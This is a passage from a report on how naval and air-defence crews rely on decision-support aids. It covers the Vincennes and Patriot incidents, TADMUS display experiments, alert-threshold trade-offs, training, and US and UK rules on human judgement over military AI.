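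Palantir later changed the system to review the underlying intelligence again before making recommendations, according to Bloomberg reporting that Keating cites. This suggests the company saw a weakness in how the system handled old data, but it does not show that the system had recommended the school.

### Would stricter operators have helped?

If low thresholds for trusting the aid caused these errors, people with higher thresholds should have avoided them. The table shows what would probably have happened if everyone involved had set a higher threshold.

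| Error | What people went by | Effect of a stricter standard for the aid |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *Vincennes*: supervisor reports an F-14 | A code on a panel still set to the airfield | Might have helped, if he had doubted the reading and adjusted the panel |
| *Vincennes*: adviser reports a descent | A colleague's spoken report | None, or harmful, because the Aegis data were right |
| Patriot: crew fires at the Tornado | The system's classification and the lack of a reply | Might have saved the aircraft, but at some risk to the crew if the missile had been real |
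| Chinese ship: analyst accepts the cargo finding | A chatbot's answer | Would probably have helped |
| Chinese ship: officials prepare to board | A standard intelligence report | None, as long as they did not know about the AI |
| Minab: strike on the school | Outdated intelligence | Unknown, because AI's part is unknown |

A stricter standard for trusting the aid would have helped mainly where people used it directly. People further along the chain were judging colleagues and documents. They may have had thresholds for trusting those too, but adjusting an aid to each operator would not have changed those thresholds.

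Procedures and workload explain much of the rest. On the *Vincennes*, the supervisor had to move the panel's setting by hand to follow the aircraft. The crew were also dealing with a jammed gun, and a sharp turn at 30 knots had thrown books and equipment off the desks. Rogers had reorganised the watch to put his most trusted air-defence officer beside him, leaving a less experienced officer to coordinate the operators at the consoles. Crist concluded that this removed a second check on the operators' reports.

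Junior people spoke up despite their rank. The coordinator, a petty officer, thought the officer in charge of air-defence coordination was weak, and investigators believed that the petty officer had taken on a leading role as a result. A more senior officer then accepted his reports without question. The captain also heard from the officer who suggested a commercial flight, but no one had both the time and the responsibility to find out whether that officer or the coordinator was right.

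The captains of the *Vincennes* and the *Sides* reached different conclusions about the same aircraft. Their situations may explain this better than any difference in personal standards. The aircraft was flying towards the *Vincennes*, whose captain, Rogers, was already in a gun battle, and it would pass the *Sides* at a distance.

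## Designing decision support for command teams

The argument for designing around individuals ends with the claim that designers must provide for each operator, not only for an average one. Whether that follows depends partly on what the aid does. The operator's standard for accepting conclusions matters a great deal if the aid issues a conclusion that the operator can only accept or refuse, but it should matter less if the aid helps operators reach their own conclusions.

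### Answers or help with reasoning

David Woods, in *Cognitive Technologies* (1985), described this choice by imagining a typical expert system of the time. The user starts a session and supplies the data the program requests, and the program gives an answer that the user accepts or overrides. The user's two jobs are to supply data and catch bad answers. Designers who judge such a program by how often it is right tend to blame users who reject its answers.

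Woods argued that the user of a decision support program is responsible for the outcome but has little control over it. If users face serious consequences for wrongly overriding the program, some will never override it. Others will always reject its answers and find reasons to call it unreliable. Woods called this a responsibility/authority double bind. By contrast, people who refer a problem to a human specialist generally hand over both the responsibility and the authority.

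The double bind is another possible explanation for operators who seem to have very low or very high thresholds. They may agree on how competent the aid should be but expect different consequences if they overrule it and are wrong. A navy could change those expectations through its rules on blame, without modifying the software.

Woods preferred programs that comment on the user's own plan, for example by warning that it lacks a precondition or pointing out a side effect, or displays that make the important relations in the data easy to see. He drew on studies of people who went to computer specialists for advice. In the unsatisfactory sessions, the specialist asked for particular facts, thought about them and announced a solution, often to a problem slightly different from the one the person had. In the better sessions, the two worked out together what the problem was.

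Aircrew at the 1994 workshop whose proceedings Taylor and Reising edited wanted something similar. They asked for information relevant to their own decision criteria, and they wanted to avoid surprises and stay in charge. But according to the workshop's summary, missions were becoming so complex, and crews so small, that aircrew would probably need more automated help than that. A naval operator with forty contacts cannot reason through every one, and a program can criticise a plan only after somebody has made one. The operator must also decide whether to heed the criticism, so a threshold for trusting the aid could still matter.

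### The TADMUS display

After the *Vincennes* shot down the Iranian airliner, the US Navy started a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress, or TADMUS. One of its products was a display for a ship's captain and Tactical Action Officer.

*Principles For Aiding Complex Military Decision Making* (Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly, 1996) explains why the researchers did not build an aid that scores every option on a list of weighted criteria. Officers have too little time to use one, and the data are too ambiguous. For example, an aircraft above 20,000 feet is generally not considered a threat and one below 10,000 feet is considered more threatening, but many aircraft fly in between. An aircraft that slows down at low altitude may be improving its aim, or may be slowing for an innocent reason. About a dozen such variables bear on a contact's identity and intentions, and their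 changes over time are often more informative than any single reading.

Experienced people under time pressure rarely compare options. In *Implications of the Naturalistic Decision Making Framework for Information Dominance*, Klein (1997) describes interviews with fire commanders about more than 30 incidents. The commanders had made over 80% of their decisions in less than a minute. They reported recognising the type of situation, thinking of the usual response and imagining whether it would work.

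The TADMUS display was meant to suit this way of deciding. *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) describes its parts. One plotted a contact's altitude and distance over time, along with the range of its weapons and the ship's. Another showed the planned responses on a timeline and marked the ones already taken. A third, called "basis for assessment", listed the evidence for and against the current assessment of a contact, what was unknown, and what an officer had to assume to accept the assessment.

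The designers wanted to leave as much of the decision as possible to the officers. Even so, the software ranked contacts by priority and assessed whether each was a threat. Most practical aids probably have to give answers like these as well as support.

Eight expert teams tried a slightly earlier version in a simulator. Each team ran four peacekeeping scenarios with many ambiguous contacts, two with its usual displays and two with the new display added. Observers checked once a minute and found the officers attending to the new display 66% of the time. With it, teams named significantly more of the contacts that independent experts considered critical, early and midway through a scenario. There was no difference late in the scenario, perhaps because the critical contacts had become obvious. Teams with the display were also more likely to take timely defensive action against imminent threats,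 but the number of contacts they warned or illuminated with radar did not change.

The teams also talked less, mainly because they had less need to pass on sensor readings by voice. On the *Vincennes*, a false report of a descent had spread by voice, and the large screens could not show changes in altitude. The revised TADMUS display has an arrow that shows whether a contact is climbing or descending, so a captain could check such a report at a glance. This would help regardless of how much each crew member trusted the system.

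The experiment is good evidence that the display helped officers follow the situation, but Morrison and colleagues could not separate the effects of the display's parts. They also report no results for contacts that the software assessed wrongly, so the experiment does not show whether officers could tell the software's good assessments from its bad ones.

### Who gained from the display

The programme's final experiment tested the display and new training together on whole air-defence teams. *Application of Cognitive Load Theory to Developing a Measure of Team Decision Efficiency* (Johnston, Fiore and colleagues, 2002) analyses results from 96 naval officers in 16 teams of six. Eight teams received both the display and the training, and the other eight received neither. In the teams that received the display, only the captain and the Tactical Action Officer had it, while the other four members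 worked at ordinary consoles.

Johnston and colleagues gave each person an efficiency score,

(team performance − own workload) / √2,

with both quantities measured in standard deviations from the average. A positive score means that the team did well for the amount of work the person reported.

| | Display and training | Neither |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Captain and Tactical Action Officer | 0.199 | −0.315 |
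| Other four members | −0.049 | 0.081 |

All six members of a team share one performance score, so the gap between the rows in each column comes entirely from workload. Multiplying that gap by √2 gives the difference in workload. The two commanders reported a workload about 0.56 standard deviations higher than their subordinates' without the display and about 0.35 lower with it.

The other four members scored slightly worse in the teams with the display and training, where any gain in team performance was about 0.18 standard deviations smaller than the increase in their own workload. This difference could be due to chance, but it raises the possibility that an aid for commanders makes more work for the rest of the team, which a study of the commanders alone would miss.

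The improvement was also mostly in correct actions that came late. Efficiency scores based on timely actions hardly differed between the two groups (0.012 and −0.054), while those based on late but accurate actions differed more (0.138 and −0.180). Johnston and colleagues take this as a sign of more deliberate work. Deliberation is useful when a team has several minutes, but a Patriot crew with one minute to decide might gain nothing from it. It is also unclear from the experiment whether the display or the training was responsible, and the researchers could not assign officers to the two conditions at random.

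### A judgement before the advice

Designers can have operators record their own view of a contact before the aid shows its label. Operators can then compare the label with their own view, and the crew's judgements stay more independent of one another. In the voting example, the team did best when all three operators decided before seeing the aid's answer. The record would also give researchers the operators' first answers, which are needed to measure appropriate reliance and which ships seldom keep.

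The best direct evidence is the drone experiment by Baker and colleagues, in which people resisted wrong advice better when it came after a delay. Klein's findings suggest that a first judgement might not take experienced operators long, since they often form one within seconds. Woods was less keen on having users work out their own answer and compare it with the machine's, because this makes the person a duplicate of the machine, when a person with different knowledge could contribute something the machine lacks. Two judgements based on the same poor radar return may well both be wrong.

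At five seconds a contact, recording a view on 100 contacts would take more than eight minutes. A crew could save time by recording views only on contacts that matter, but these are hard to choose without revealing the aid's label. If the software asked for a judgement only when it had labelled a contact hostile, the operator could infer the label from the request. Mixing in other contacts helps only a little. Suppose the aid labels ten of 100 contacts hostile, and the software asks about those ten and ten others picked at random. An operator who gets a request then knows that the contact has a one in two chance of being labelled hostile, up from one in ten.

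A trigger that operators can see for themselves, such as any unidentified aircraft coming within 30 miles, does not reveal the label. The label would also have to stay off everyone else's display until the operator had answered, because a colleague might read it aloud. The whole crew would therefore wait a few seconds for the label, which makes this measure a poor choice for the fastest engagements.

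### Evidence against the conclusion

Early TADMUS tests found that some teams kept their first assessment of a contact throughout a scenario, regardless of new information. An aid that offers its own answer could make this worse by giving people a reason to stop looking. The "basis for assessment" list was intended to counter this tendency. If the list shows that a contact counts as a threat only on the assumption that it is armed, an officer can send a friendly aircraft to check.

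The officers thought the list helped substantially when the data conflicted and they had time to read it, and they rated it highly for helping them avoid attacks on friendly and neutral craft. But they looked more often at the parts of the display that gave a quick overview. Most of the evidence for the list itself comes from these ratings, and ratings of explanations have been a poor guide to how much the explanations help.

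A list that simply counts items of evidence can also mislead, because some items are stronger than others. Suppose 90% of hostile aircraft and 60% of harmless ones fail to answer a radio warning, while 10% of hostile aircraft and 60% of harmless ones are climbing. Silence multiplies the odds that an aircraft is hostile by 1.5, and a climb divides them by six. If the odds start out even and the two signs are independent, silence raises the probability to 60%, and a climb then lowers it to 20%. On a list that counted items, the two signs would cancel out. Three weak signs of hostility would appear to outweigh the climb, although together they might multiply the odds by less than four, which is too little to offset a division by six.

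For fast decisions, the display could show the strongest piece of evidence against the conclusion beside the label and leave the full list for later. Reading one item takes a second or two. However, such evidence would also appear beside correct labels and might lead some operators to reject them. To find out whether it does more good than harm, researchers would have to count how many wrong labels and how many correct labels it leads operators to reject.

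### Marking what came from an aid

A report can state which of its conclusions came from software. If three people then told a captain that an aircraft was hostile, the captain could find out whether they had judged it independently or were repeating the same software conclusion. Labelling conclusions this way might also have led officials to question the false report about the Chinese ship sooner.

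The case for marking rests more on incidents like this than on experiments. Marking adds only perhaps two or three words on a voice circuit, but a crude version would soon become useless. If software touches nearly every report, labeling a report "AI-assisted" gives the reader no useful information. The mark needs to apply to individual statements and show what a person did about each one. "System says hostile, not checked" and "system says hostile, radar track checked" call for different responses. On the shared display, the mark could stay attached to the contact's label, so speakers would not have to remember to repeat it.

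Marking which labels came from the aid also lets each person in the chain of command apply their own threshold for trusting them. An officer who would never fully trust AI may then discount a label that a careful operator has verified. Recording the operator's check along with the label's source gives that officer a reason to accept the label.

### Training that includes failures

Unlike the measures above, training takes no time during an engagement. It is meant to teach operators where an aid goes wrong, which they cannot learn if the aid always works in exercises. Ordinary practice may not show them enough errors either. If an aid mislabels 5% of contacts, an operator who practises on 20 contacts has a 36% chance of seeing no errors.

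Instructors can add failures to exercises, but an operator who sees the aid fail on 30% of contacts there may expect the same at sea and reject correct labels. Instructors should therefore tell trainees the real error rate and explain which conditions cause the errors. If the aid learns from data, they may also have to repeat the training after each update, because an update can change which contacts the aid gets wrong.

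The evidence for such training is mixed. Teaching Skitka's students about both types of error reduced errors of commission but not omissions. TADMUS training addressed teamwork and decision-making in general. In *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training*, Johnston, Paris and Smith planned about five and a half hours of it, cut from a possible twelve and a half. After a practice scenario, the whole team watched a replay on the commanders' display and paused it at difficult moments, such as when an aircraft came within weapons range before leaving its own country's airspace. The replays also showed the other four members what their commanders could see, and so what they still needed to report. In the later analysis, the teams that had both the training and the display exchanged information and communicated significantly better than the others.

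Nathan Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, argues that people who work with opaque military AI should think of themselves as handlers, like dog handlers, rather than users. Wood thinks a list of dos and don'ts cannot produce the trust a team needs in matters of life and death. On this view, the person does most of the adapting, so a navy would focus on teaching operators how one common system behaves. Under the argument about thresholds, it would instead build a system that adjusts to each operator.

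### Letting operators set the alert level

An aid could adjust to the operator by changing how readily it raises an alert. Suppose it gives every contact a threat score. Scores average 0 for harmless contacts and 2 for hostile ones, and each group follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The table shows what three operators would get from the same 100 contacts, ten of them hostile, if each chose a different alert threshold.

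| Alert when the score exceeds | Alerts | Hostile contacts missed | Chance that an alert is right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 37 | 0.7 | 25% |
| 1 | 23 | 1.6 | 37% |
| 2 | 7 | 5.0 | 71% |

An operator who distrusts an aid that is often wrong might choose the strictest alert setting, and would then find that most alerts were right. But the aid would be no better at telling hostile contacts from harmless ones, and at that setting it would miss half of the hostile ones. The operator may come to trust the aid more even though it has become more dangerous to rely on.

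The best alert setting depends mainly on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm, which depends on the ship's situation. Two operators doing the same job on the same watch should therefore want the same setting, even if their personalities differ. A better reason to give them different settings is that one checks alerts faster than the other. At two minutes per alert, 37 alerts take 74 minutes to check and seven take 14. If some operators cannot keep up, the commander could redistribute the contacts instead of changing the setting.

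Different settings also make alerts hard to interpret. An officer who hears that "the system has raised an alert" should put the chance that the contact is hostile at 25% or 71%, depending on whose console raised it. Without an alert, the chance also depends on the setting, and is about 1% at the most sensitive and about 5% at the strictest. Woods cites models in which alarms rapidly lose value as evidence if the automation is biased towards or against sounding them, even when it is a sensitive detector.

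Giving operators different alert cut-offs does not give a crew varied opinions, because all three cut-offs are applied to the same score. Every contact that scores above 2 also scores above 0.5, so the operator with the lower cut-off sees all the alerts that the operator with the higher one sees. Uneven reliance, by contrast, improved the majority vote because the operators who ignored the aid used their own judgement.

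### Keeping the conclusion the same for everyone

Designers can avoid these problems by giving everyone the same conclusions and alerts and varying only the explanation. For the conclusion "probably not a merchant ship", a trainee might see every rule behind it, while an experienced officer sees only "27 knots, outside the shipping lanes". If they disagree, they are still discussing the same conclusion, and the commander still has a single picture of the situation.

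This is the better form of adaptation for a command team, but explanations can raise trust without improving judgement, so the trainee may accept more wrong labels as well as more correct ones. Two operators who see different reasons for the same label may also think they have separate evidence for it. If one says "it's too fast" and the other says "it's outside the lanes", a listener could easily mistake these for independent judgements, although both came from the same aid. Everyone should therefore see the strongest evidence against the label and be able to open the full explanation a colleague is using.

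The officers who tested the TADMUS display wanted to rearrange it and to override its priorities and threat assessments. Morrison and colleagues think this is because officers reason by settling on an intermediate conclusion, such as a contact's priority, and building on it. If an override changed only one officer's console, the captain and the Tactical Action Officer could work from different priorities without knowing it. Applying overrides to the shared picture, with the officer's name attached, would let officers build on their conclusions and let others question them.

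A team can share a picture that is wrong. CNA, a research organisation that works for the US Navy, measured the shared picture of four-person teams in a search game by how much the players' recommended target squares overlapped. A crew that accepted every label from one aid would score very well on such a measure even if the labels were wrong, so it needs to be used alongside a count of correct decisions.

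Adapting an aid to each operator's threshold would also require measuring that threshold, which would take many trials per person, and the threshold might later change. Wood points out that a peacekeeping force may distrust a highly lethal drone that a regular army unit trusts, because their missions differ. The British operator who judged doubtful labels by the consequences of a mistake suggests that a threshold can change even within a single watch.

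Operators who seem to have different thresholds for the accuracy they require before trusting an aid may only have seen different samples of its results. Suppose an aid is right on 85% of contacts, and each operator eventually finds out whether it was right on 25 of them. One operator could easily see it get 19 right (76%) and another 23 (92%). If both require 80%, only the second will trust it. If four operators pooled their records, they would have 100 contacts, and the typical error in their estimate of the aid's accuracy would fall from about seven percentage points to three and a half. A shared record of the aid's results, broken down by type of contact, would therefore remove some disagreement without anyone having to measure the operators' thresholds.

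Designers need to provide for operators who differ in skill, workload and role, and the TADMUS results show that one display can affect two parts of a team differently. There is much less reason to tune an aid to each person's standard for trusting it, which is what the final step of the argument was meant to support.

### What military rules require

The main American rule is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, reissued in January 2023. Designers must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over weapon systems with autonomous functions, and the systems' hardware and software must be rigorously verified. The directive also calls for training that teaches operators and commanders what a system can and cannot do. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, the US government has described "appropriate"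 as a flexible term, with no fixed level of judgment that suits every case.

The directive applies only to weapon systems. An aid that only labels contacts may therefore fall outside it, even though its label can lead a crew to fire. This would depend largely on whether the department treated the aid as part of the weapon.

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, covers military AI broadly but is not legally binding. It asks states to test these systems rigorously for their intended uses. It is also unusually direct about overreliance, asking states to train the people who use or approve the systems to understand the systems' limits and reduce the risk of automation bias.

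Britain's JSP 936, which the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024, sets rules for dependable AI across defence. It puts into practice ethical principles that the ministry adopted in 2022. One of these requires that the relevant people have an appropriate understanding of an AI system and its outputs, and that designers build in ways to achieve this. The principle allows explanations to vary with a person's role.

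On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09, its directive on autonomous weapons, within 90 days, partly to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", according to the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego. A week later, Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary with concerns about any revision that shortened testing or limited commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgement. The update was still pending in late July, when Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argued for tightening the directive's definitions.

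The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill would require the department to ensure that personnel exercise appropriate levels of human judgement. This requirement would apply to planning attacks with AI, so it could cover decision support that the directive leaves out. But NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* notes that the text does not specify what that judgement would look like, and that the bill had not yet reached the Senate floor.

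None of these provisions specifies testing with operators of differing skill, or with whole command teams. Trials with a few expert users, each working alone, could satisfy a requirement for rigorous testing. But they would miss a weak operator who refuses good advice, a reviewer who stops checking because a colleague is careful, and a subordinate whose workload rises when the commander gets a new display.

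Testing with teams is practical. The TADMUS researchers ran 16 full teams through four half-hour scenarios each, which took one or two days per team. More recently, the US Air Force has run a series of experiments with air battle managers and AI tools. After the first experiment, Colonel Christopher Cannon said machine support could "dramatically reduce decision time and improve decision quality" (AFCEA, *Air Force Accelerates Battlefield Decisions With Human-Machine Teaming*). To test reliance as well, organisers would have to plant some wrong recommendations, mix strong and weak operators in the same crews, and record what each person thought before seeing the aid's answer.
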